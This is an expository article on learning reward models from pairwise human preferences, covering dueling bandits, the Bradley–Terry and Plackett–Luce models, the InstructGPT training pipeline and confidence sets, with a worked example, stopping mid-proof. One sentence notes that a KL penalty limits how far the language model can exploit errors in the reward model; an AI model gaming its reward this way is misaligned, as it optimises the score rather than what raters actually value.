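# Learning from pairwise human preferences with linear reward models and confidence sets

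## Comparisons, bandits and how AI assistants are trained

Learning from pairwise preferences is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses people's choices between two options to infer what they value. Its best-known use is training AI assistants. Paid raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a training procedure uses many thousands of these choices to learn a reward, a number that measures how good an answer is. In the version with the most complete mathematical theory, the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the request and the answer, and only the weights are unknown. A finite number of comparisons can't determine the weights exactly, so the method also keeps a confidence set, which contains all the weights that remain plausible given the data, and uses it to decide which answers to compare next and how far to trust the result.

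### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Scores are harder to interpret than comparisons because nobody has fixed what a 7 means, and two raters, or one rater on different days, can use the scale differently. A 7 for one answer and a 4 for another appear to show how much better the first is, which a comparison can't, but the three-point gap has no fixed meaning. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, gave the taste of food and the perceived quality of search results as examples. Neither has a natural unit, yet people can easily say which of two dishes or result pages they prefer.

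Search engines face a related problem because users tend to click whatever is near the top of the page, relevant or not, so click counts partly measure position. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) relies on a method that avoids this problem. The engine mixes the results of two rankings into one list, and the clicks show which ranking served the user better.

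In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested learning from comparisons on simulated robots and Atari games. People compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to judge a pair. In some domains they found comparing clips easier than scoring them, and the system learned just as much from the comparisons. The raters did not need to know how to do the task, since someone who cannot steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still tell which of two attempts looks more like one.

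A single comparison holds at most one bit and gives no direct information about how much better one option is than another. Adding ten points to every reward would leave every comparison unchanged, so comparisons can never fix the zero point. Perfectly consistent raters would reveal only the order of the options, so the size of the differences can be inferred only when raters are inconsistent. If raters choose A over B 95 times in a hundred, and A over C only 55 times, it is reasonable to infer that B is much worse than A and C only slightly worse.

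### The bandit problem

The mathematics for choosing under this kind of uncertainty comes from the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and decides which arm to pull with each coin. In the general version, which Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul explain in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a learner repeatedly picks one option, or arm, and observes a noisy numerical reward for it, but not the rewards the other arms would have given in that round. The learner therefore has to balance exploitation, which means choosing the arms that have given high rewards so far, against exploration, which means trying arms whose reward is still uncertain because one of them might be better.

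In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information, called the context, before it acts. For an online shop, the context might be what the shop knows about the visitor, and the arms might be the products it could recommend. The best arm varies from round to round, so the goal is to learn a policy, which is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an arm in each context.

Regret measures the total reward the learner loses by not always choosing the best response. It is the sum, over all T rounds, of the difference between the reward of the best response in that round's context and the reward of the response the learner chose. Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner has to try a few bad responses to find out which ones are bad. With a good method, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

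### When only the winner is visible

In a dueling bandit the learner picks two responses in each round and sees only which one wins. Regret then has to count both of them, because the user has to put up with both. With a reward function in the background, the loss in one round is

r(best) − ½ · [r(first choice) + r(second choice)].

Much of the literature defines regret using win probabilities instead of rewards. Suppose the best response would beat one of the chosen responses 70% of the time and the other 60% of the time. These probabilities exceed an even chance by 0.2 and 0.1, and the regret of that round is their average excess, 0.15. Regret is zero only when the learner compares the best response with itself, which gives it no new information.

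Dueling algorithms need their own rules for choosing pairs. Saha explains in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* why an ordinary bandit algorithm fails if it treats each pair as a single arm that gives a reward when its first member wins. The pair with the highest expected reward is the best response against the worst one, so the algorithm would settle on that pair and keep showing users the worst response, with regret that grows in proportion to T.

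They also need many comparisons when two arms are closely matched. Yue and colleagues proved that their method needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor, to determine which of two arms is better, where ε is the amount by which the better arm's chance of winning exceeds one half. Identifying the better arm therefore takes about a hundred times as many comparisons when it wins 51% of the time as when it wins 60%.

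There may be no best arm, because A might usually beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, point out that a population of users can have circular preferences even when no individual in it does. Their remedy is to choose randomly among policies, since for any set of preferences, some mixture of policies wins at least half of its duels against every rival. The linear theory instead uses a reward function, which rules out circular preferences because numbers have an order. This is a substantive assumption about people.

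### Two lines of work

In 1927 the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to place stimuli or attitudes on a scale using only pairwise comparisons. In 1952 Bradley and Terry published the model that most later work uses, in which the probability of preferring one option to another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between their rewards.

Yue and Joachims moved from measuring preferences to acting on them. Their learner keeps a current candidate for the search engine's ranking function, tries a small random change, and moves in that direction if the changed version wins the duel. They proved that its regret grows no faster than T to the power ¾. Dudík and colleagues added context and required the learner to do as well as the best mixture of policies from a very large class, without assuming that a reward exists. Saha (2021) instead assumed that each item has d known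 features and a reward linear in them, which lets the theory handle a practically unlimited supply of items. Saha gave a simple algorithm with regret of order d√T and a more elaborate one of order √(dT), ignoring logarithmic factors, and showed that no algorithm can improve on √(dT) in general. The difficulty depends on the number of features and hardly at all on the number of items, which is important if the items are pieces of text. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) then extended the contextual problem beyond linear rewards to general classes of functions.

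Meanwhile, other researchers came to preference learning from robotics. Earlier attempts to train agents on human preferences had assumed rewards linear in hand-written features. Christiano and colleagues replaced those features with neural networks and ran three processes in parallel: an agent acts, people compare clips of its behaviour, and a reward network learns to predict their choices. The agent trains on the reward this network supplies. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The reward network used the Bradley–Terry model, with an added 10% chance that a rater answers at random. The team chose questions by uncertainty, asking about the clips on which the predictions of several reward networks varied most, though in some tasks this made performance worse. The bandit theorists and the robot trainers thus shared a model of human choice and a concern with which question to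 ask next. But the theorists' proofs were for simple rewards, and the robot trainers had none for the complicated rewards they used.

Later work applied the method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to text, first to continue passages in a given style and to write summaries. OpenAI then used it to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3, to follow general instructions.

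### The InstructGPT pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three training steps. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and about 40 contractors wrote and rated responses.

In the supervised step, contractors wrote good answers themselves, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

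To train the reward model, OpenAI next had a rater rank between four and nine of its own models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. These comparisons overlap heavily, since one bad answer loses to all the others. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all comparisons from one prompt together instead. The overlap can also mislead anyone computing a confidence set, because 36 comparisons from one ranking provide much less information than 36 independent ones. The reward model was a copy of the supervised model with its last layer removed, retrained to output one number for a prompt and an answer. OpenAI then shifted the numbers so that the contractors' own answers scored zero on average, which is one way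 to set the zero point that comparisons leave undetermined.

In the reinforcement learning step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model, rather than human raters, scored the answers. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A KL penalty, which lowered the reward when the language model moved away from the supervised model, limited how far the language model could exploit errors in the reward model.

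Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the comparisons used for training were noisy. Any two of the contractors who produced the training data agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were not trained on with about 70% accuracy.

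*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) connected the two lines of research by analysing this pipeline as a contextual bandit with a linear reward. The parts of the pipeline correspond directly to the parts of the bandit problem, though each match is approximate.

| InstructGPT | Bandit problem | Where the match is loose |
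|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Context | Prompts come from a stored collection, not from live rounds |
| Answer | Response (arm) | The possible answers are practically endless, and raters see a handful |
| Rater's choice between two answers | Duel | Raters rank several answers at once, and they are not the users who wrote the prompts |
| Reward model | Estimated reward | Training changes the features as well as the weights |
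| Fine-tuned language model | Policy | The KL penalty ties it to an earlier model |

The most important difference between dueling bandits and OpenAI's training is when the pairs are chosen. A dueling bandit chooses each pair using all earlier results. OpenAI could in principle have alternated between collecting comparisons and retraining, but most of its comparisons came from the supervised models, before reinforcement learning. Regret is then the wrong measure, because a contractor paid to read a bad answer loses nothing by it. Zhu and colleagues instead measure how far the final policy's expected reward falls below that of the best possible policy. Regret becomes relevant again when an assistant in everyday use shows its users two answers and asks which they prefer.

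### One answer or many steps

Ouyang and colleagues themselves call the setting of their last step "a bandit environment". It presents a random prompt, takes one answer, returns a reward and stops. The next prompt does not depend on the answer. (A language model does write its answer piece by piece, but the bandit view treats the finished text as a single arm.)

The contextual bandit doesn't fit a long conversation, because the learner's own choices affect the contexts it meets later. A misleading first answer, for example, changes what the user asks next. Similarly, if an AI agent deletes a file at step three of a computer task, it has to manage without the file at step thirty. The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and also changes the state of the world. The contextual bandit is the special case with only one step, where actions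 don't affect a later state. Part of the theory still applies to many steps. If raters compare two whole runs, Zhu and colleagues add up the features over all the steps and obtain an error bound of the same form. But a comparison of whole runs doesn't show which step was the mistake, and planning over many steps is harder than picking one answer.

### Where comparisons still matter

If a program can check the result, as with a sum that has a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests, training can use that check as the reward instead of a rater's judgement. Comparisons remain useful where no such check exists, as is the case for much of what people ask for. In the InstructGPT data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, which are easier to mark automatically, made up about 18%. Those shares date from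 2022, and today's mix may well differ because there is so much more coding and agent work. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) still lists RLHF among the common methods of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant.

### The decisions to make

Anyone who sets out to learn a reward from comparisons has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

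1. Which features describe a prompt and a response, how the reward gap translates into a chance of winning, and how to fit the weights.
2. How large to draw the confidence set around the fitted weights.
3. Which two responses to show next, if the system is in use and still collecting comparisons.
4. Which policy to adopt, if the comparisons are already in and no more will come.
5. How to move from a linear reward to a language model: whether to train a separate reward model at all, and how tightly to hold the new policy to the old one.
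6. How to estimate uncertainty once the reward is a neural network.
7. Which comparisons to pay for when the labelling budget is small.
8. What to do about raters who disagree, or whose choices no single reward function can explain.

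## Modelling comparisons with a linear reward and fitting it

Write φ for the feature vector, the list of d numbers that describes a prompt and a response together. The linear reward is then

r(prompt, response) = θ · φ(prompt, response)

Here θ is a vector of d unknown weights, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If the features are scores for an answer's completeness and brevity, the weights in θ are the values that raters place on one point of each.

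Suppose a rater compares two responses to the same prompt. Write x for the first response's feature vector minus the second's. The reward gap is then θ·x, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the rater prefers the first response:

P(first wins) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁) turns the first form into the second. The odds of a win are exp(θ·x), so each extra unit of reward multiplies them by about 2.7.

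One way to derive this formula is to assume that the rater perceives the reward gap with a random error and picks the first response whenever the perceived gap is positive. If the error follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one) with scale 1, the result is Bradley–Terry, a special case that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) works out. The scale of the error therefore sets the unit of reward, and at a gap of one unit the better response wins 73% of the time.

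### Saturation

| Reward gap | Better response wins | Slope of the curve, σ′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 raises the win rate by 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 5 to 6 raises it by 0.4. The better response wins all of 100 comparisons about half the time if the gap is 5 and about 78% of the time if it is 6, so even observing 100 wins out of 100 hardly helps to distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 6.

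This flattening is called saturation. The slope, σ′ = σ(1 − σ), shrinks roughly like exp(−|gap|). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, point out that a reward estimate can be far from the truth on a pair with a large gap and still predict nearly the same choices, so the rater's answer does little to correct it. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the ability of either.

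The size of a reward gap matters even when the winner is obvious, because the weights are later used to trade features off against each other. Raters may all agree that a correct answer beats a wrong one, but a learner trained only on such pairs can't estimate how much brevity a bit more correctness is worth. The curvature constant κ, the largest value of 1/σ′ over the possible gaps, is about 150 if gaps can reach 5, and it makes the error bounds for the confidence set much wider. Some projects also ask raters how much better the winner is. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes reward models trained on answers such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", which give some direct information about the size of the gap.

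### What comparisons cannot reveal

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the reward's zero point for that prompt, because adding a constant to both rewards leaves their difference unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model's raw score is not an absolute measure of quality, and that developers should test the model on comparisons it was not trained on. If a reward model gives 3 to an answer about tax law and 1 to a poem, comparisons within each prompt provide no grounds for calling the tax answer better. Raters would have to compare responses to different prompts, which the formula allows but InstructGPT's raters did not do.

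The same cancellation removes any feature that the two responses share. Prompt length, for example, is the same for both responses, so its entry in x is always zero and its weight never affects a prediction. A constant term in the reward would also cancel, so Shen, Sun and Ton leave it out.

Comparisons inform θ only along the directions in which the compared responses differ. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Missing Coefficients* that the likelihood is flat in the remaining directions. For example, if the more complete answer in every pair were also longer, with the differences in completeness and length always in the same proportion, the learner could estimate one combination of the two weights but not each weight separately. More pairs of the same kind would not help. The problem can also arise between subjects. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons support conclusions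 only about items or features that similar comparisons connect, so a dataset that compares poems only with poems is a weak basis for judging anything else.

Zhu and colleagues fix the additive constant by requiring the entries of θ to sum to zero. This loses no generality if each response has its own indicator feature, because θ is then a list of rewards and the condition only sets their average to zero. With two features such as completeness and brevity, however, it restricts the model by forcing one weight to be the negative of the other. The example below omits this condition.

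The scale of θ is also a convention. If the rater's noise has scale τ instead of 1, the probability of a win is σ(θ·x/τ), and doubling both θ and τ leaves it unchanged. A large fitted θ can therefore mean that raters care strongly about the features, or only that they judge consistently. Zhu and colleagues set τ to 1 and leave the length of θ free. Shen, Wu and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, then fit τ separately. Both conventions preserve the ratio between any two weights, and therefore the order of the responses.

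Learning the reward from comparisons is harder if each response can have its own noise level. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, in such a model with normally distributed rewards, comparisons alone cannot determine the level of the rewards or the common scale of the rewards and noise. It proposes collecting additional labels on individual responses to fix this.

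### Where the features come from

A language model converts a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers called the last-layer embedding, and its final layer turns these into probabilities for the next word. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues outputs a single number instead of probabilities. If the final layer of such a model takes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, the reward is exactly linear in the embedding, no matter how complex the earlier layers are. Zhu and colleagues take this embedding as φ and assume that training changes only the final layer's weights.

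Holding φ fixed assumes that the embedding already contains everything raters care about, in a form that a weighted sum can use. It also assumes that the embedding does not change while the weights are learned. The second assumption did not hold for InstructGPT, because its training could adjust every layer. Zhu and colleagues list valid confidence bounds for slowly changing features as an open problem.

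Some evidence suggests that the approximation can work. Shen, Sun and Ton fed embeddings from open language models into a small network. They chose which pairs to label by applying the linear formulas to that network's last layer, and they retrained the whole small network after each batch of labels. This worked well, and they conjecture that the embeddings were already close to linear features. They warn that the approach depends on embeddings that contain the relevant information.

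The alternative is to use named features, which make the fitted weights readable. Shen, Wu and colleagues describe each short story by 16 scores, including length, coherence, imagery and quality of dialogue, and each radiology summary by 29. Language models simulated users with various tastes, each of whom made 100 choices, and the team built a personalised model from the weights inferred for each user. Leaving out ties, these models beat an equal-weight model in about 92% of comparisons on radiology summaries, 77% on image captions and 64% on stories. Some of the tastes had no matching feature, so a rough linear description can be useful even when it is incomplete. But the same simulated users made the choices and judged the results, which is an easier test than using a crowd of real people as judges.

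A missing feature can distort the fitted weights as well as add noise. Shen, Wu and colleagues show that as the dataset grows, the fit converges to the weights whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Suppose raters care about accuracy, φ has no entry for it, and the more complete answers in the dataset also tend to be more accurate. The weight on completeness will then reflect the raters' preference for accuracy. With a different set of pairs, the same raters would produce different weights.

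### The likelihood and its derivatives

Let y be 1 if the first response won a comparison and 0 if it lost. If the comparisons are independent, the logarithm of the probability of all the observed results is

ℓ(θ) = Σ [ y · log σ(θ·x) + (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(θ·x)) ],

with one term in the sum for each comparison. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes this as large as possible. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression, with feature differences as the inputs and no intercept.

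To find the maximum, differentiate. Because σ′ = σ(1 − σ), the derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(z)) is −σ(z). Both cases equal y − σ(z), and the chain rule supplies a factor x:

∇ℓ(θ) = Σ (y − σ(θ·x)) · x

Each comparison thus adds a term to the gradient that points along its own feature difference and is scaled by the prediction error. The term is large when the outcome is an upset and close to zero when the expected option wins. At the maximum, the terms sum to zero.

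A second differentiation gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the likelihood falls away around its peak. For the negative log-likelihood it is

H(θ) = Σ σ′(θ·x) · x xᵀ,

where x xᵀ is the d-by-d table of products of the entries of x. A comparison contributes most when the two responses have very different features and yet nearly equal rewards. The result y has dropped out, so the learner can work out how informative a comparison would be before anyone makes it, given a guess at θ.

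The Hessian also shows that the negative log-likelihood is convex. For any vector v, vᵀHv is the sum of σ′(θ·x)·(v·x)², which can't be negative. Any local minimum is therefore also a global minimum. If the feature differences span all d dimensions, the function is strictly convex and has at most one minimum. InstructGPT's loss contains the same logistic formula, but convexity is no longer guaranteed because the features are trained along with the weights.

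### A running example

In this invented example, responses have two features, completeness and brevity, and raters have made 110 comparisons. In 100 of them, the first response was one point more complete and equally brief, so x = (1, 0), and raters preferred it 73 times. In the other 10, the first response was one point briefer and equally complete, so x = (0, 1), and raters preferred it 6 times. The example deliberately includes ten times as many comparisons for completeness as for brevity.

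Each comparison involves only one feature, so we can fit the two weights separately. The gradient for completeness is 73 − 100·σ(θ₁), which is zero when σ(θ₁) = 0.73, so θ₁ = log(73/27) ≈ 0.99. Similarly, θ₂ = log(6/4) ≈ 0.41.

In real data, comparisons differ in several features at once, so fitting the weights requires an iterative method. Each step of Newton's method adds the gradient divided by the Hessian to the current estimate. Starting from zero, the gradient for completeness is 73 − 50 = 23 and the Hessian is 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the first step gives 0.92. The second gives 0.993, which is within 0.002 of the answer.

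At the estimate the Hessian has the entries 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 19.7 for completeness and 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4 for brevity, with zeros off the diagonal:

H = diag(19.7, 2.4)

The likelihood is about eight times as sharply curved in the completeness direction as in the brevity direction.

Now let the system choose between two new responses. Response A has the features (1, 0): complete, but not brief. Response B has the features (0.5, 1.5): half as complete, but much briefer. The estimated rewards are

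- A: 0.99 × 1 + 0.41 × 0 = 0.99
- B: 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.41 × 1.5 = 1.11

B scores higher, and the model predicts that a rater would choose it over A about 53% of the time. But if just one of the ten brevity comparisons had gone the other way, they would have split 5 to 5, the weight on brevity would have been zero, and A would have led by 0.99 to 0.50.

### When the likelihood has no maximum

Suppose instead that the briefer response had won all ten brevity comparisons. The probability of that result is σ(θ₂)¹⁰, which is 4% at θ₂ = 1, 62% at θ₂ = 3 and 94% at θ₂ = 5. It keeps rising towards 100% as θ₂ grows but never reaches it, so no finite weight maximises the likelihood.

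The same thing happens whenever some θ orders every pair correctly, because doubling that θ doubles every gap in the right direction and makes all the observed results more probable. A single one-sided feature is enough, as the ten brevity comparisons show, even if the results on the other features are mixed. With last-layer embeddings, the problem is almost unavoidable in small datasets because an embedding may have several thousand entries. If there are no more comparisons than entries, and no feature difference is a linear combination of the others, some θ orders all the pairs correctly, even if the raters chose at random.

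Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a single comparison can make the estimate of a weight badly wrong. Raters compare one pair of responses n − 1 times and a second pair once, and the weight affects only the comparison of the second pair. The weight's true value is −1, so the worse response in that pair has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, maximising the likelihood drives the estimate towards plus infinity, and more data on the first pair cannot correct it.

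One remedy is to limit the length of θ. Zhu and colleagues assume that θ has length at most B and every feature vector has length at most L, so no reward gap can exceed 2LB. This keeps the estimate finite and limits saturation, but it assumes a limit on how decisive raters can be. Shen, Wu and colleagues scale their features so that gaps lie between −1 and 1. They point out that fixing the noise scale at 1 would then confine every win probability to between 27% and 73%, which would rule out a rater who is right 95% of the time.

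The other common remedy is a ridge penalty, which subtracts (λ/2)·‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. This adds λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood, so the penalized function curves upward even in directions that no comparison has tested, and there is exactly one solution. With λ = 1, if the shorter response wins all ten comparisons, the fitted weight on brevity is about 1.6 instead of infinity.

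However, the penalty can shrink some weights more than others. In the original example, setting λ = 1 reduces the weight on completeness by 5%, from 0.99 to 0.95, but the weight on brevity by 29%, from 0.41 to 0.29, because there are fewer comparisons to estimate it from. The estimated rewards become 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B, which reverses the order of the two responses. The rest of the example uses the unpenalised weights.

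Shen, Wu and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the extra stability is worthwhile. They used a prior distribution over the weights, which has a similar effect to a penalty. With up to 100 comparisons, their estimates varied less from one sample of feedback to the next than maximum likelihood estimates did, but models built from the maximum likelihood weights often produced outputs that the simulated users liked better.

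### Rankings of more than two responses

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, such as those InstructGPT's raters produced, by treating each ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best of the K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is exp(its reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over the responses still available. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these probabilities. When K = 2, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

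We can extend the running example with a response C, whose features (0, 0) give it a reward of 0. The exponentials of the three rewards are about 3.02 for B, 2.70 for A and 1 for C. The probability that B comes first is 3.02/6.72, or 45%. The probability that A then beats C is 2.70/3.70, or 73%. The ranking B, A, C therefore has a probability of about 33%.

The learner can fit θ to such data by maximising the full Plackett–Luce likelihood, or by splitting each ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, and applying the Bradley–Terry formula to every pair. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that one response ranks above another is the same as under Bradley–Terry, and Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true θ.

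Splitting a ranking into pairs ignores the dependence between them. If a ranking puts B above A and A above C, it must also put B above C. Three independent comparisons of A, B and C would give a circular result about 19% of the time at these rewards, so the split likelihood assigns that much probability to results no ranking can produce.

The cost shows up as extra variance. For the full likelihood, Zhu and colleagues show that with many rankings the estimation error approaches a normal distribution, whose covariance is the inverse of the expected Hessian divided by the number of rankings. For the split version the inverse Hessian is no longer the right answer, and the covariance becomes

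J⁻¹ · E[g gᵀ] · J⁻¹, again divided by the number of rankings,

where J is the expected Hessian of the split loss for one ranking and g is the gradient from one ranking. With independent pairs, E[g gᵀ] would equal J and the expression would collapse to J⁻¹. By a classical result in statistics, the split estimate can't have a smaller variance than the full one in the long run.

The loss is easy to calculate when all K responses are equally good. One can then express the information in a ranking as the number of independent comparisons of random pairs that would provide the same amount. This number is 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) for the full likelihood and 3K(K−1) / (2(K+1)) for the split version.

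| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with the full likelihood | Worth after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting therefore loses only about 6% of the information in a ranking of four and 12% in a ranking of nine. Ignoring the overlap when calculating the uncertainty is far worse, because it makes the variance for rankings of nine look 3.3 times smaller than it is.

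Simulations by Zhu and colleagues point the same way. They drew three-dimensional features and true weights at random, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted θ by both methods. Both errors shrank as the data grew, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four. The simulated rankings came from the Plackett–Luce model itself, so the experiment confirms the statistics and leaves open whether people rank answers this way. (The error bounds that Zhu and colleagues prove for finite data actually look worse for the full likelihood, by a factor that grows with K. They put this down to a loose proof.)

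Later results don't settle which method to use. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can reduce the number needed under Plackett–Luce, but also found that a splitting-based method ran faster and performed better in experiments on the same data. It also cites a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that when preferences are nearly certain, small changes in some of them can greatly change the predictions for others under both models, though less so under Plackett–Luce. Both methods have been used in practice. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the Starling language models used the full ranking likelihood.

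Judging by the arithmetic, the choice of likelihood seems to matter less than the quality of the rankings. Long rankings are harder for raters, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to have people rank no more than seven options at once. InstructGPT's longest rankings had nine. Plackett–Luce assumes that a rater separates the sixth-best answer from the seventh-best with the same care as the best from the second-best. If raters tire and order the bottom half carelessly, both the full and the split likelihood treat those choices as if they had been made carefully.

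## Building the confidence set

In the running example, response A would have ranked ahead of response B if one brevity comparison had had a different result. A confidence set lets us measure this fragility, because the range of rewards its weights give a response shows how uncertain that reward is.

### What the set promises

A 95% confidence set comes from a procedure that, if the team collected fresh data many times, would produce a set containing the true weights θ* at least 95% of the time. The permitted failure rate is written δ, here 0.05. The guarantee holds whatever θ* is, so it doesn't require a prior belief about which weights are likely. The 95% describes how often the procedure succeeds, not the probability that a particular set contains θ*, because a set that has already been computed either contains θ* or doesn't.

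All this assumes the model holds. Suppose half the raters put a weight of 3 on completeness and the other half put −1. Across all raters, the more complete answer wins 61% of the time, which a single weight of 0.45 reproduces exactly. After 10,000 comparisons, the 95% interval would run from 0.41 to 0.49 and would describe none of the raters. The set shrinks as data accumulate whether or not the model is right, so a small set doesn't show that the model fits.

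### The large-sample ellipse

The simplest confidence set relies on an approximation. With many comparisons, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is close to normally distributed, and its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian H. For two weights, the 95% set is the ellipse

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ 5.99

because the sum of two squared standard normal variables stays below 5.99 with probability 95%. The square root of 5.99 is 2.45, and the range of rewards for a response with features φ is

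φ·θ̂ ± 2.45 · √(φᵀ H⁻¹ φ)

In the running example, H = diag(19.7, 2.4). The half-width of the ellipse is 2.45/√19.7 = 0.55 for completeness and 2.45/√2.4 = 1.58 for brevity. The completeness weight therefore lies between 0.44 and 1.55, and the brevity weight lies between −1.17 and 1.99. Because the brevity range includes negative values, raters might dislike brevity.

Response A has the features (1, 0), so its reward is 0.99 ± 0.55. For response B, with features (0.5, 1.5), the calculation is

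1.11 ± 2.45 · √(0.5²/19.7 + 1.5²/2.4) = 1.11 ± 2.39

Brevity accounts for almost 99% of the variance under the square root. B has the higher estimated reward, but its true reward could be as low as −1.28. The reward gap between B and A is 0.11 ± 2.39, so the chance that a rater prefers B to A could be anywhere from 9% to 92%.

This multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because the ellipse covers all responses at once, whereas an interval with 1.96 is right for one response chosen in advance. Covering all responses matters if the learner is going to search through them for the best. The multiplier grows with the number of weights, reaching about 11 for 100 weights and 65 for an embedding with 4,096 entries.

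Ten comparisons are also too few for the approximation. If the true brevity weight were 2, raters would choose the briefer response 88% of the time, and in 28% of datasets they would choose it in all ten comparisons. The maximum likelihood estimate would then be infinite, so the ellipse would be undefined.

### One sample size or all of them

The ellipse is approximately valid at one sample size, fixed before the data arrive. Clerico, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis*, distinguish such a set from a confidence sequence, which is a list of sets, one for each sample size. Writing Θₙ for the set after n comparisons, the two promises are:

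- One sample size: for the chosen n, the probability that Θₙ misses θ* is at most δ.
- All sample sizes: the probability that Θₙ misses θ* for any n at all is at most δ.

The difference matters once someone checks the results before all the data are in, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. With normally distributed data and ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one of the ten 95% intervals misses is about 19%. A learner that updates after every comparison computes far more than ten intervals.

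A further problem is that choosing comparisons adaptively, based on earlier results, can bias the observed win rates. Suppose a learner tests a feature once, then drops it if it loses and tests it once more if it wins. If the feature makes no difference to raters, the observed win rate is 0% with probability 1/2, 50% with probability 1/4, and 100% with probability 1/4. Its average is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. The average is too low because the learner stops after an early loss and never collects the data that could offset it.

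Proofs that treat the compared pairs as fixed therefore don't apply to a system that picks its own pairs. Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020) note this limitation of their own interval in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, and avoid using it directly in their bandit analysis. The confidence sequences described below solve both problems because their proofs allow each pair to depend on all earlier data.

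### An ellipsoid for finite data

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that needs no large-sample approximation. It holds for a fixed sample size and for comparisons chosen without regard to the results, so it suits a dataset that is already complete.

As before, θ has length at most B (a number, unrelated to response B), and every feature vector has length at most L. The estimate θ̂ is the vector of length at most B that best fits the comparisons, and its error is Δ = θ̂ − θ*. The matrix V is the average of x xᵀ over the n comparisons, so it reflects how often and how strongly the compared responses differed in each direction. For a vector v and a matrix M, ‖v‖_M = √(vᵀMv) is the length of v when M sets the scale in each direction. The loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by n, and g is its gradient at θ*.

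The proof begins with the curvature of the loss. Its Hessian is the average of σ′(θ·x) · x xᵀ, and no reward gap can exceed 2LB, so every slope σ′ is at least

γ = σ′(2LB) = 1 / (2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB))

This makes the loss strongly convex, which means that it rises away from θ* at least as fast as a certain quadratic bowl:

loss(θ̂) ≥ loss(θ*) + g·Δ + (γ/2) · ‖Δ‖²_V

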